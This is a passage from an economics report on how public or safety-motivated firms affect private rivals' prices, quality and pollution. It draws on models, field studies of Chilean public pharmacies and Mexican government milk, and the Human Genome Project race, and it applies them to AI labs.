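Once the firms have chosen their qualities, the public firm wants people to buy the better product only if they value the extra quality at more than it costs to produce. It therefore sets its price so that the two prices differ by as much as the two costs. The private firm charges 25 above cost, so the public firm does too.

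If the public firm's price were fixed, the private firm would choose a quality of 15, matching the taste of the buyer who is undecided between the two products. But when the private firm raises its quality, the public firm raises its price, which lets the private firm charge more. The private firm therefore chooses a quality of 17.5, which happens to be the average taste of its own customers.

The match is exact because tastes are evenly spread. Laine and Ma (2017), in *Quality and competition between public and private firms*, found that with most other patterns of taste, the two qualities are either both too high or both too low. They also found that the public firm can have either the better or the worse product. Both cases occur in the United States, where many public universities in the western states are better than private colleges, while the best universities in the Northeast are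 private.

Welfare can depend on which product the public firm makes. In one of Laine and Ma's examples, demanding buyers are more common than undemanding ones. The qualities are ideal if the public firm makes the better product, but slightly too low if it makes the worse one, which reduces welfare by only about 0.3 percent. In another example, most buyers care little about quality and a few care a great deal. Welfare there seems to be about 36 percent lower than ideal when the public firm makes the better product, but this outcome is not an equilibrium because the public firm could raise welfare by switching to a low quality.

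The public firm also needs everyone to buy. If some people might not, its price affects both which product people choose and whether they buy at all. For people to choose correctly between the products, it should charge as much above cost as its rival does, but it should charge exactly its cost for them to decide correctly whether to buy. Laine and Ma point out that a public firm with several private rivals has the same problem.

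A firm that cares more about buyers' gains than about profits also distorts the market. It would sell at cost, and if the qualities in the example stayed the same, its rival's market share would fall from a half to a quarter. Some people would then buy the cheaper product even though the extra quality is worth more to them than it costs to produce. Laine and Ma recommend that the public firm maximize total welfare, and that the government tax the firms' profits and return the money to buyers.

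### Quality that comes from research

In these models, quality adds to the cost of every unit. Quality that comes from research may be a better comparison for AI, because a firm pays for it once, however many customers it has. Lutz and Pezzino (2010), in *Mixed oligopoly, vertical product differentiation and fixed quality-dependent costs*, analyze this case and also let consumers choose not to buy. Their public firm chooses its quality to maximize welfare but then sells to maximize profit, like a hospital where doctors decide on treatment and managers set prices.

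The table gives their results multiplied by 1,000.

| Firms compete in | Owner of better product | Owner of worse product | Better quality | Worse quality | Buyers' surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Private | Private | 253 | 48 | 43.2 | 69.1 |
| Prices | Private | Public | 278 | 135 | 72.4 | 76.5 |
| Prices | Public | Private | 375 | 53 | 59.2 | 77.1 |
| Quantities | Private | Private | 252 | 90 | 40.2 | 62.4 |
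| Quantities | Private | Public | 250 | 39 | 35.0 | 63.2 |
| Quantities | Public | Private | 374 | 77 | 54.1 | 70.2 |

When firms compete in prices, the public firm can push its rival to raise quality by improving the worse product, because the private firm then improves the better one to stay ahead. The public firm loses money in this case, however, so it would need outside funding.

When a public firm and a private firm compete in quantities, the private firm lowers its quality in response to a better public product. If the public firm makes the worse product, it sets its quality even lower than a profit maximizer would, so that it takes fewer customers from the better product. Buyers are worse off, and welfare rises by only about 1 percent.

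Lutz and Pezzino also compare having a public firm with setting a legal minimum quality. Under price competition, a public firm that makes the lower-quality product chooses the same quality that a welfare-maximizing regulator would require. Under quantity competition, a binding minimum lowers welfare, while the public firm raises it.

### Taxing and subsidizing quality

Kuo, Lai and Ueng (*Privatization neutrality with quality and subsidies*, 2019) found that the right policy on quality depends on who owns the firms. In their model, two sellers stand at opposite ends of a street. All buyers value quality equally but prefer a nearby seller, and quality is again a fixed cost.

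Two profit maximizers supply too little quality, because each expects the other to respond to an improvement by cutting its price. A fully public firm instead raises its price when its rival's product improves, so that more people buy the better product. The private firm can then charge more too, which gives it too much reason to improve.

Suppose the cost of quality rises with its square and the best quality is 100 at each firm. Two profit maximizers choose about 67 each. If one firm is public and quality is fairly expensive, the public firm chooses about 97 and the private firm about 205. The two profit maximizers achieve 89 percent of the possible welfare gain from quality, and the mixed pair achieves 46 percent. So when a public firm leads its rival to spend more on quality, the extra spending may be wasteful.

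The right tax on quality brings the mixed market to the best outcome, and the right subsidy does the same for the private market. But if the state owns only part of the public firm, no single tax or subsidy rate can do this, because the two firms charge different prices as well as choosing the wrong qualities. Ownership therefore matters, contrary to the privatization neutrality theorem.

### When a private seller can congest the public option

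The quality of a public service can also depend on how many people use it. In *Luck Out or Outpay?*, Mekonnen (2026) studies a private seller that competes with a free public option of limited capacity. If too many people apply to the public option, a lottery decides who gets a place.

In an example from Mekonnen, scaled up to 100 people, 25 value the service at $1, 50 at $4 and 25 at $11. The private seller has no costs. Without a public option, it charges $4, sells to 75 people and makes $300. Buyers gain $175 in total.

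Now suppose the government offers 25 free places, hoping to serve the people who could not afford the private price. The private seller raises its price to $7.33 and sells only to the 25 people who value the service most. The other 75 apply for the free places, so each has a one in three chance of getting one. Someone who values the service at $11 would gain $3.67 on average by applying, so they will pay up to $7.33 for guaranteed access.

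The gains to users fall from $175 to about $167, even though some of them now get the service for free. The seller's profit falls to $183, so it would still prefer to have no public option. But if there is one, the seller earns more when the public option is crowded. If the number of free places fell to 15, the seller could charge $8.80 and make $220.

Adding places always improves the odds for people who rely on the public option. It also lowers the private price if the values people place on the service are spread evenly from zero upwards, but it may not if they are spread differently.

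Competition among private sellers weakens their incentive to crowd the public option. A seller that turns customers away loses all the revenue from them, while every private seller benefits from customers' lower chance of getting the public option. With enough sellers, the incentive disappears.

The government can also remove the incentive by letting everyone enter the lottery before they decide whether to buy. In the example, the private price would return to $4 and users would gain about $256. But people who value the service at $1 would have only a one in four chance of a place, because wealthier or keener applicants would compete with them. A lab that gave away a limited amount of a safe AI service would face the same choice between rules.

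### Pollution and the response of rivals

Buyers have little reason to pay for quality that mainly protects other people. Economists model this by subtracting the harm from pollution when they calculate welfare. A public firm then counts all the harm it causes, while a private firm counts only the taxes or other penalties it has to pay.

In the rising-cost example with a = 100, k = 1 and one private rival, suppose each unit also causes 30 of harm to outsiders, whichever firm makes it. The public firm now expands output until the price equals q₀ + 30, the cost of its last unit plus the harm, while the private firm still expands until the price equals 2q₁.

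| Case | Public or first firm's output | Private rival's output | Welfare after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public firm ignores pollution | 40 | 20 | 1,400 |
| Public firm counts pollution | 22 | 26 | 1,628 |
| Both firms maximize profit | 25 | 25 | 1,625 |
| Best for society | 23.3 | 23.3 | 1,633 |

When the public firm takes pollution into account, it cuts its output by 18 units. The price rises and the private firm adds 6 units, so pollution falls by only 12. More rivals would replace a larger share of the cut, and three would replace 60 percent of it.

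The public firm can even increase pollution by holding back output if its rivals are dirtier. With one rival, this happens if each unit the rival produces pollutes more than three times as much as one of the public firm's. With three rivals, the threshold is about 1.7 times. A public firm that moved first would take this effect into account.

The public firm also does hardly any better here than a profit maximizer would in its place. Profit maximizers already produce less than buyers would like, which happens to limit pollution. A firm that maximized ordinary welfare and ignored pollution would do much worse than either.

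### Cleaning up instead of cutting back

A polluter can also clean up without producing less. Suppose a firm can remove x units of pollution at a cost of 1.5x², so that removing one more costs about 3x. The private firm removes none, while the public firm removes 10 units, stopping when removing another would cost as much as the harm it would prevent.

The private firm doesn't respond to this cleanup, because it changes neither the public firm's output nor the price. None of the reduction in pollution is therefore offset, and welfare rises by 150. The public firm's different choice of output raised welfare by only 3 over the all-private market.

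A public firm that can clean up cheaply can also take business from a polluting rival. If it could eliminate all its pollution by spending an extra 10 on each unit, it would make 34 units instead of 22, and its rival would make 22 instead of 26. In AI, a lab with cheap and effective safeguards could likewise release more products than one that could reduce risk only by holding products back.

A tax can change what the private firm does, but a single tax can't easily correct both output and cleanup. In the example, a tax of about 6.7 on each unit of output would lead both firms to make the ideal 23.3 units. If the government taxed pollution at that rate instead, the private firm would remove only 2.2 units of it. A pollution tax of 30 would make the private firm remove the right amount but cut its output to 14.

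Poyago-Theotoky describes a 2014 model by Pal and Saha in which a tax on output and a subsidy for cleanup solve the problem while the public firm stays fully public. In a 2006 model by Bárcena-Ruiz and Garzón, privatizing the public firm can be harmful under a pollution tax, because the tax makes firms cut output that is already too low. Privatization makes sense only when there are enough private firms.

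Cleanup may also require research, which rivals can learn from. In a 2021 model by Lee and Park, also described by Poyago-Theotoky, firms do this research before choosing their output. If the research is effective, the government should subsidize it and keep the public firm, however much rivals learn from it. If the research is ineffective, a pollution tax is better than a subsidy, and the government should keep the public firm only when rivals learn a lot from the research.

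### Which kinds of safety are like quality

Reliability and privacy fit the quality models fairly well. A hospital may pay much more than a hobbyist for an AI system that rarely makes mistakes, but both would prefer fewer mistakes at the same price. A commercial lab therefore has its own reason to provide these kinds of safety. A safety-motivated lab might lead it to provide more, as in Lutz and Pezzino's model of price competition, but this does not always happen in models with other kinds of competition.

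The models also assume that buyers can see quality before they buy. Customers can test how often a system makes ordinary errors, but they may not be able to tell whether it would leak their data under attack. If they can't, they won't pay more for the safer product, even though it would benefit them.

Some safety measures do not raise quality for every buyer. A system that refuses to help with a cyberattack is less useful to an attacker and may also frustrate a legitimate security researcher. The results about vertical differentiation depend on the assumption that all buyers prefer more of the same quality, so they do not apply to these measures.

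Catastrophic risk is closer to pollution than to product quality. Even a customer who cares a lot about catastrophe gains almost nothing personally by choosing the safer lab, because a lower risk protects everyone, including people who buy from its competitors. This makes the risk a hazard externality even when every customer is a possible victim.

A lab that cleans up, by paying for safeguards that do not affect its products or its speed, gives its rivals no commercial reason to become less careful. If it cuts back instead, by releasing less, its rivals will release more when labs' choices are strategic substitutes. The risk may then rise if the rivals are much less careful than the lab is.

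Pollution is still an imperfect comparison. The harm in the example adds up across firms, while a single AI catastrophe could make everyone's other precautions irrelevant, so a careful lab's safeguards are worth less when its rival is reckless. Suppose two labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Eliminating the risk at one lab lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 19 percent to 10. If the other lab's chance is 50 percent, the same improvement lowers it only from 55 percent to 50.

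Many safety measures protect both customers and outsiders. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and is worth $600,000 to a lab's customers and $5 million to everyone else. A profit maximizer would not adopt it, even if it could charge customers the full $600,000, but a welfare maximizer would. If research brought the cost below $600,000, a profit maximizer that could charge customers for their full benefit would adopt it too. A safety-motivated lab could therefore reduce the risk its rivals create by making safeguards cheaper and sharing them, even if those rivals ignore harm to outsiders.

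## Field and market studies: do public sellers discipline private ones?

The models predict anything from lower private prices to the disappearance of private sellers. Several governments have opened shops or schools next to private ones, and economists have measured what the private sellers did next. But governments rarely choose locations at random, so a public pharmacy may open in a town where drug prices were already rising.

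### Public pharmacies in Chile

In 2008, a collusion scandal broke out over Chile's three largest pharmacy chains, which have around 80 percent of the market. In October 2015, the mayor of a large county opened a nonprofit public pharmacy. The mayor's popularity soared, other mayors copied the idea, and by the end of 2018, 146 of Chile's 344 counties had a public pharmacy. *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) uses the different opening dates to measure how private pharmacies responded.

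The public pharmacies charged about a third as much as private ones for the same drugs. They did not seek a profit, and about two thirds of them bought mainly through a state agency that also bargains for public hospitals and clinics. But they were much less convenient. Each county had one, with limited opening hours and longer waits, and the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home. A public pharmacy offered about 2 products for a given active ingredient, while the private pharmacies in a county offered about 15.

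Atal and colleagues followed private sales and prices of 176 active ingredients in 66 local markets from 2014 to 2018. Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies were selling 3.8 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their prices were 1 percent higher (about 0.6 to 1.4 percent, allowing for the margin of error).

The public pharmacies probably did cause the increase in private prices. Counties that opened one were larger and richer than those that didn't, and many mayors opened theirs shortly before the local elections of October 2016. But among the counties that opened one, the order of opening had little to do with local drug prices, and slow sanitary permits seem to have delayed some openings. Private prices also showed no unusual trend before the openings. The price index gives each drug a fixed weight, so the increase does not simply reflect a shift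 in sales from cheap drugs to expensive ones.

### How a cheap rival can raise prices

A seller that loses customers has a reason to cut its price to win them back. But if the customers who leave are the ones who care most about price, those who remain will accept a higher price. Chen and Riordan showed in 2008 that either effect can be stronger.

Suppose a private pharmacy can supply a medicine for $1. Fifty people would pay up to $10 for it and another fifty would pay up to $6. The pharmacy charges $6, sells to everyone and makes $500, because charging $10 would make only $450.

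A public pharmacy then opens on the other side of town and charges $2. The first group finds it too inconvenient to consider. The second group values medicine from the public pharmacy at $5, so they gain $3 each by buying there. To keep them, the private pharmacy would have to cut its price to $3, which would leave it with a profit of $200. It makes more, $450, by letting them go and charging the others $10. The fifty who switch gain $3 each, and the fifty who stay lose $4 each.

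Economists call this market segmentation. Atal and colleagues think it explains the Chilean result, although they infer it from prices and did not observe which customers left. Prices rose by 0.7 percent in markets where private pharmacies tended to be close to the public one, and by 1.3 percent where they were farther away. This supports their explanation if a public pharmacy competes more strongly with private ones nearby, but they advise caution about the comparison. A similar comparison, based on how many products the public pharmacy stocked, doesn't help because the paper's table and text give opposite results.

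Evidence from different kinds of drugs is also ambiguous. Private sales fell more for drugs that treat chronic conditions (4.5 percent) than for others (2.8 percent), but prices rose by about 1 percent for both. On its own, the loss of price-sensitive customers should have raised prices more for chronic drugs, but losing more sales also gives a pharmacy a stronger reason to cut its price, so the two effects may have offset each other.

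### Who gained and who lost

Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2023) estimate the effect on household budgets in a longer working-paper version of *The Economics of the Public Option*. People who switched to a public pharmacy saved about $144 a year, while those who stayed with private pharmacies paid about $2 more. Few people switched, so the average saving was only $3.50. Ignoring the rise in private prices would overstate this average by more than 60 percent.

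In the average county, consumers saved a total of about $179,000 a year and the public pharmacy lost about $164,000. The net gain is small, and the calculation leaves out the inconvenience of using a public pharmacy and assumes people bought the same amount of medicine as before. The study found no effect on avoidable hospital stays, though it could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 percent.

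To see whether people stayed away because they didn't know about the public pharmacies, the researchers also ran an experiment in Santiago in October 2016. Interviewers enrolled 826 people who were leaving private pharmacies. They gave a randomly chosen group a flyer with the address of the local public pharmacy and a description of its low prices and long waits. Nearly 70 percent of the participants already knew about the public pharmacy.

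Two months later, the researchers reached 514 participants by phone. Among those who had not received a flyer, 2.8 percent had bought from the public pharmacy. The flyer raised this by about 2.3 percentage points, although the estimate is imprecise. Ignorance may therefore have kept some customers away, but the great majority did not switch even after learning about the low prices. The experiment cannot confirm the effect on private prices, because it randomized information rather than pharmacy openings.

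The flyer also seems to have raised support for the mayor by about 6 percentage points. A mayor may therefore open a public pharmacy to win votes, whereas the public firm in the models is run only to maximize welfare.

### Government milk in Mexico

A similar policy lowered private prices in Mexico, where the state company Liconsa sells fortified milk through its own stores. *Should the Government Sell You Goods?* (Jiménez-Hernández and Seira, 2022) uses records of milk purchases by thousands of urban households to study the opening of more than 1,500 new Liconsa stores.

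As in Chile, the public product cost about a third as much as private ones and was worse in some ways. Customers had to register, buy at a set time each week and sometimes line up at 6:30 in the morning. The milk also did worse than private brands in a blind tasting.

A year after a store opened nearby, households were 10 percentage points more likely to buy government milk and 3 points less likely to buy private milk. The price of private milk fell by about 2.4 percent, and the average price households paid fell by 3.8 percent because some of them had switched to the cheaper government milk. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira found no sign that private suppliers left the market or offered fewer products.

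Liconsa did not choose its store locations at random, and they tend to be closer to poor households. But prices of other goods, such as soft drinks, did not change in the same way when a store opened, so a general fall in local prices cannot explain the result.

In the medicine example, the outcome depends on how much the people who value the private product most also value the public one. Suppose the first group now values the public pharmacy's medicine at $8 instead of ruling it out. At a price of $2, they would gain $6 by buying there, so they will pay the private pharmacy no more than $4. The private pharmacy does best by charging everyone $3, half its original price, and it keeps all its customers, who are better off.

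Government milk in Mexico may have been a realistic alternative for more of the private sellers' customers than public pharmacies were in Chile. More than 90 percent of Mexican households had a member eligible to buy it. In January 2010, 18 percent of all households and 15 percent of those with high socioeconomic status bought some. Government milk accounted for 13 percent of the urban milk market by value, while Chile's public pharmacies reached a market share of about 4 percent. The two markets differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. Atal and colleagues note that most other studies of public competition have also found that prices fall, so Chile may be the exception.

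Jiménez-Hernández and Seira also estimated a model of the milk market to ask whether the government could have spent the money better. In the model, closing the stores and giving households the same money as cash would have raised private prices by 2.4 percent and left consumers as a group worse off, with a loss equal to 12 percent of the program's cost. Poorer households gained more from government milk than they would have from cash, but richer households would have preferred the cash.

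Vouchers for private milk would have been worse for consumers than cash, because they would have increased demand for private milk and sellers would have captured about a quarter of the subsidy by raising prices. With a fixed budget, the public seller did better because it also weakened private sellers' market power. This does not contradict the privatization neutrality theorem, which allows the government to set a subsidy of any size.

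These comparisons are less certain than the measured fall in prices because they depend on a model of what households and sellers would have done under policies Mexico did not try. They also cover only consumers' gains, and the stores need a government subsidy of 40 to 50 percent of the cost of producing and distributing the milk.

### School closures and school quality

Private schools may find it harder than milk sellers to survive the loss of some customers, because many of a school's costs stay the same when a few pupils leave. Dinerstein and Smith (2021), in *Quantifying the Supply Response of Private Schools to Public Policies*, studied a reform that changed how New York City funds its public schools. The number of private schools fell in response.

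According to a summary from the American Economic Association, the shrinking supply of private schools accounted for one fifth of the enrollment gains at public schools that received more money. If such a school gained 100 pupils, about 20 came because some private schools had closed or never opened, and the rest would have come anyway.

The one-fifth figure comes from a model of how families choose schools and how private schools decide whether to operate. Dinerstein and Smith estimated 32 percent in a 2016 draft, so the result may depend on the details of the analysis. By either estimate, a study that assumed a fixed number of private schools would have missed a substantial part of the crowding out.

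Neilson, Dinerstein and Otero (2020), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Public Provision in Education Markets*, found that new public schools in the Dominican Republic both crowded out private schools and disciplined them. Public enrollment rose and many private schools closed, while the survivors lowered prices and improved quality.

In the free-entry model, a public firm crowds out private firms without disciplining the survivors, but all firms in that model sell the same product. Private schools differ in location and quality, so a new public school can put pressure on a surviving private school nearby, beyond any that new private schools had already applied.

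Even when the surviving schools are better, how much pupils learn overall also depends on how good the new public schools are and which private schools close. Using a model, Neilson and colleagues found that the amount of public schooling that maximizes learning does not steadily rise or fall as the quality of the new schools improves. More public places reduce private schools' market power but can also drive out good private schools.

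A government can also improve the public schools it already has. In *Crowding in Private Quality* (2023), Andrabi, Bau and colleagues evaluated a program of grants to public schools in Pakistani villages that had several public and private schools. The program selected villages at random, which makes it easier to attribute later differences to the grants. Because it selected whole villages instead of individual schools, the study could also capture how private competitors responded.

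After four years, test scores in public schools were 0.2 standard deviations higher in villages that received grants, roughly enough to move an average pupil to the 58th percentile. Scores rose by the same amount in those villages' private schools, which received no grants. The improvement was larger at private schools that faced a greater threat to their market power. The program was 85 percent more cost-effective when the private schools' response was counted.

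The experiment is strong evidence that a better public competitor can make private ones improve. It tested the effect of improving public schools in markets where parents already had several schools to choose from, so we can't infer from it what happens when a public school first opens. Some of the gain could also come from pupils moving between schools, since a private school's average score can rise when its weaker pupils leave.

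### California's insulin

In January 2026, California began selling insulin under its own brand, CalRx. Three companies control more than 90 percent of the global insulin market. The state signed a $50 million contract with the nonprofit drugmaker Civica to develop the insulin, according to KFF Health News' *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin* (August 2026).

The state's CalRx (2025) fact sheet lists a price to pharmacies of $45 for a pack of five insulin pens and recommends that they charge customers no more than $55. By the state's figures, most popular brands cost between $89 and $411 before retail markups and discounts. Biocon makes the insulin, and pharmacists can substitute it for the well-known brand Lantus, so it is a much closer substitute for private products than Chile's public pharmacies were for private pharmacies. Customers can also get it from pharmacies they already use.

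Sales have nevertheless started slowly. KFF Health News found that the state, where nearly 3.7 million adults have a diabetes diagnosis, had distributed more than 120,000 packs in seven months but did not know how many had reached patients. One pharmacist in San Francisco had two boxes in stock and had dispensed none. Another in Sacramento had never heard of the product, although Lantus had been on back order for about two weeks. Geoffrey Joyce, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, called California's generic drug effort largely symbolic at this stage.

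The medicine example shows why awareness matters. When the public product was a good alternative for everyone, the private pharmacy cut its price from $6 to $3. If only half the people in each group know about the public pharmacy, the private pharmacy makes $200 by charging $3 and keeping everyone, but $250 by charging $6 and selling only to the fifty who don't know about the public one, so it leaves its price at $6.

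Limited capacity has the same effect. If everyone knows about the public pharmacy but it has medicine for only fifty people, chosen at random before anyone buys, the private pharmacy again charges $6. If people must instead choose between buying and entering the lottery, the private pharmacy's price can even rise, as in Mekonnen's model.

Insured patients may also have little reason to look for cheaper insulin. Drugmakers and pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers, told KFF Health News that they already cap many patients' costs at $35 a month. A low list price matters most to people without insurance and to insurers. By August, four health plans had agreed to cover CalRx insulin, and Blue Shield of California, one of the insurers involved, welcomed the extra supply. Pressure on the large drugmakers may therefore have to come from insurers.

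It will be hard to tell whether CalRx lowers other companies' prices, because California's cap on what insured patients pay for insulin took effect in the same month. KFF's *Exploring Insulin Cost-Sharing Caps for Patients with Private Coverage* (2026) counts such caps in 29 states and the District of Columbia.

*CVS Caremark reaches settlement with FTC over insulin suit* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that CVS Caremark, a major pharmacy benefit manager, agreed in July to stop favoring costlier versions of drugs on its standard coverage lists. Express Scripts, another benefit manager, had accepted similar terms earlier in the year. Either change could lower prices or shift sales independently of CalRx.

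Comparing California with other states would not solve the problem, because Civica planned to sell the same insulin to pharmacies across the United States from January 1, under its own name outside California. If the product puts pressure on the large drugmakers, it could do so in every state at once.

Civica Rx's *New report* (2026) estimates that patients and health plans that switched to CivicaScript, Civica's line of low-cost generic medicines, saved more than $16 million in 2025. The estimate leaves out everyone who stayed with another company. It would overstate the total benefit if rivals raised their prices, as private pharmacies did in Chile, and understate it if rivals cut them, as milk sellers did in Mexico.

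### What the studies leave out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns prices, enrollment and closures. Atal and colleagues mention that public pharmacies could weaken drug companies' incentive to do research, but they expect the effect to be small because Chile provides so little of those companies' revenue. That reasoning would not apply to an AI lab that competed with its rivals for customers worldwide.

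Of these outcomes, test scores in Pakistan are the closest to safety because they measure quality instead of price. But better teaching benefits the pupils whose parents pay for it, so the study is a poor guide to the hazard externality.

The Chilean result suggests one way a safety-motivated lab could make its rivals less careful. Suppose 30 of a commercial lab's customers would each pay $10 a month more for a safeguard that costs the lab $200 a month to run. The safeguard brings in $300, so the lab provides it. If a safety-motivated lab then wins over 20 of those customers, the safeguard brings in only $100 and the commercial lab drops it. The customers who leave are better protected, but those who stay lose the safeguard. The commercial lab might instead improve its safeguards to win customers back, which would resemble how private schools in Pakistan responded.

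## Past research races between public and private laboratories

The best-documented race between a public and a private laboratory is the one to sequence the human genome, which means reading the order of the about 3 billion chemical units, called bases, that make up human DNA. Models of research races usually cover cases where a public lab replaces a private one, but in this race a public project was already under way when a company, Celera, entered in 1998.

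### The public project changes its plans

The US government's Human Genome Project began in October 1990 as a 15-year program with a budget of about $3 billion. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy ran it, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, later became a partner. In 1993, Collins and Galas reported in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that the work was on track for its first goals.

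The Human Genome Project planned to do most of its sequencing late. According to *Human Genome Research*, a Department of Energy page, a major aim of the early years was to make mapping and sequencing 10 to 20 times more efficient. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, told Congress in June 1998 that the cost of sequencing had fallen from $10 a base in 1990 to about 50 cents (Collins 1998, *The Human Genome Project*). Sequencing 3 billion bases would have cost $30 billion at the first price and $1.5 billion at the second. So although the project had finished only about 4 percent of the genome by May 1998, it was not necessarily far behind.

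That month, the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer and the biologist Craig Venter's research institute announced the company that became Celera. Nextgov's *DNA decoding draws competition* (1998) quotes their promise to "substantially complete" the sequence in three years. *Managing “Big Science”* (Lambright, 2002), a history of the public project, puts the planned cost of the private effort at $300 million. Celera would break the whole genome into random fragments, sequence them and reassemble them by computer. The public project mapped large pieces first, which took longer but made the fragments easier to reassemble.

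The public project's target dates then moved several times.

| Date of plan | Target for a rough draft | Target for the full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None | 2005 |
| June 1998 | None | 2005, or sooner if possible |
| September 1998 | End of 2001 | 2003 |
| 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |

The public project's funding and methods also changed. Within days of Celera's announcement, the Wellcome Trust doubled its support for its sequencing center to $330 million. The NIH bought hundreds of new machines. Collins stopped the mapping work and concentrated 85 percent of the sequencing in five of the project's 16 main centers, whose directors held a conference call every Friday. One center ran 19 hours a day.

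On June 26, 2000, President Clinton announced that the public project and Celera both had rough drafts of the human genome, and officials called the race a tie. The two teams published separately in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing the genome, while the public project continued and declared its sequence complete in April 2003.

### How much of the speed came from rivalry

Some of the acceleration would have happened without Celera. In the mid-1990s, two of the public project's leading scientists urged Collins to begin sequencing at full scale and to accept slightly lower accuracy. In December 1997, five months before Celera's announcement, Collins was already discussing a reorganization with the heads of the main centers. Applied Biosystems, a Perkin-Elmer company, had finished developing a much faster sequencing machine by January 1998, and would have had good reason to sell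 it to the public project even if Celera had not existed. The machine made Celera possible and also sped up the public project, so Celera's launch and the public project's acceleration would have come at about the same time even without any rivalry.

*The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (Goodman, October 1998) quotes Collins as admitting that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect." But Collins said the project would keep its bolder schedule even if Celera withdrew. Another project scientist noted that the public centers had been ready for such a step for some time.

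These statements deserve some caution, since a public agency has little to gain from admitting that a company forced it to hurry. Smaglik's *Private Genome Sequencing Effort May Hasten Separate Public Venture* reported that leaders of both efforts spoke of cooperation and partnership at the congressional hearing in June 1998. Collins told Congress not to see them as a race. By then the Wellcome Trust had doubled its funding, and its program officer had called it "completely and utterly stupid" to leave the job to a private company.

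The rough draft is the clearest sign of a response to Celera. Before May 1998, Collins had resisted calls to trade accuracy for speed. Afterwards he proposed a draft covering 90 percent of the genome, partly to undercut any patents Celera might seek. The project later brought the deadline for this draft forward by 18 months. It already knew about the new machines when it set the first deadline, so their existence alone cannot explain the change. The machines may have worked better than expected, and the project also had more money. But Lambright links the change to the growing competition, and notes that the planned draft became less complete as the deadline came closer.

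The project finished the full sequence about two years before its original target. Rivalry probably accounts for less than the full two years, because the project had reported being ahead of schedule as early as 1995.

It is harder to tell whether the public project made Celera faster. Celera promised a sequence in three years and had a draft in about two, and Venter's business associates wanted to win. But Celera could use everything the public project released, so some of its speed came from its rival's work.

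A public lab that cares only that the discovery is made would not usually respond as this one did. In the race with running costs described earlier, such a lab chooses a speed of 0.23 when it works alone and slows to 0.20 when a private lab enters. If the discovery is worth $100 million to society in public hands but only $40 million in private hands, all of which goes to the private lab, the public lab instead speeds up to 0.28. This second case fits the genome race better, because the public scientists feared that if Celera won, researchers would have to pay it for access to the genome.

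### Free data and Celera's temporary rights

In February 1996, the Human Genome Project's leading scientists met in Bermuda and agreed to publish new human sequence data within 24 hours. The previous American policy had let researchers keep data private for six months. According to the White House, free release was a condition of the project's funding from then on.

The rule both helped and hurt Celera. Collins complained of having to give a competitor new data every day, but Celera could no longer sell exclusive access to anything the public project released. The rule also made it difficult to merge the two efforts. In talks in December 1999, Celera asked for exclusive rights to distribute the combined data commercially for up to five years, while Collins thought six to 12 months was enough.

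Celera could earn money from even a short monopoly. From 2001, it let anyone view its sequence and academics use it for noncommercial research, but it barred them from redistributing the data. Companies had to negotiate a license for any product based on the sequence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

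Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how these rights affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, Celera sequenced 1,682 before the public project did, and controlled each one until the public project resequenced it in 2002 or 2003. For every gene, Williams counted the scientific papers linking it to a disease or other trait, and checked whether anyone sold a diagnostic test based on it.

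By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3 percent of Celera's genes were used in a test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. Some public teams had started with genes of known medical importance, leaving Celera with less promising ones, so Celera's rights may not explain the whole gap. When Williams accounted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the remaining gap was 20 to 30 percent.

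Two further comparisons avoid most of this problem. The first follows the same genes over time, and papers about a gene became more frequent once it entered the public domain. The second compares the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications do not predict which group a gene fell into, so the extra year of control was close to random. Research on the second group soon reached the same annual pace, but through 2009 those genes remained less likely to have a known link to a trait. The results are consistent with each extra year of control permanently reducing the total research on a gene by a year's worth.

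This does not show that Celera's entry did harm on balance, and Williams doesn't claim it did. If each year of Celera's control over a gene meant a lost year of research on it, the losses across all the genes it controlled added up to about 2,300 years. Getting the other 26,200 genes about a month earlier would make up for that, if all genes were equally worth studying. Celera may well have sped up the sequencing by more than a month. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment could have rewarded Celera without restricting its data. For example, a government could have bought Celera's rights and made the sequence public.

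### Seeds and crop genes

Agriculture has a much longer history of public and private research side by side, but without a single goal to race toward. Naseem recounts that American public institutions spent more on agricultural research than companies did in the first half of the 20th century. In the 1960s, 94 percent of private agricultural research went into machinery, chemicals and the processing of crops after harvest, where a company could keep most of the benefits. Public institutions did much of the work on plants and livestock, where the benefits were harder for a company to keep.

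Companies moved into plant breeding as biotechnology advanced and intellectual property rights grew stronger. Growth in public spending had slowed since the mid-1970s, and by the mid-1990s private spending exceeded public spending by 55 to 65 percent. The new technology and stronger property rights explain this shift at least as well as the possibility that public research had been holding private research back. The spending totals are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

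Naseem also describes a case in which public competition seems to have disciplined private firms. In 1970, Congress gave breeders new rights over plant varieties, which could have let a few companies dominate the seed market. A 1985 study by Butler and Marion found little sign that competition had weakened, and attributed this to public breeders who kept releasing varieties that anyone could use. Their explanation was a judgment about one industry, made without a similar market that lacked public breeders for comparison. By the late 1990s, parts of the industry had become highly concentrated anyway. One company sold 71 percent of American cottonseed, and the four most active firms' share of field trials of genetically modified crops rose from 63 percent in 1995 to 79 percent in 1998.

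In 2004, Naseem and James Oehmke applied a model of research races between public and private labs to crop patents. In Bontems and Vercammen's summary of this line of research, the public lab again raises welfare by slowing the race. But neither Naseem's spending figures nor Butler and Marion's study of competition tests whether public crop scientists slowed private labs.

### Does public research draw in private research?

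Researchers have also studied more broadly how government research spending affects private research. Simply comparing public and private spending would be misleading, because governments and companies both spend more on promising fields. The best studies therefore rely on public funding given for reasons unrelated to a field's promise.

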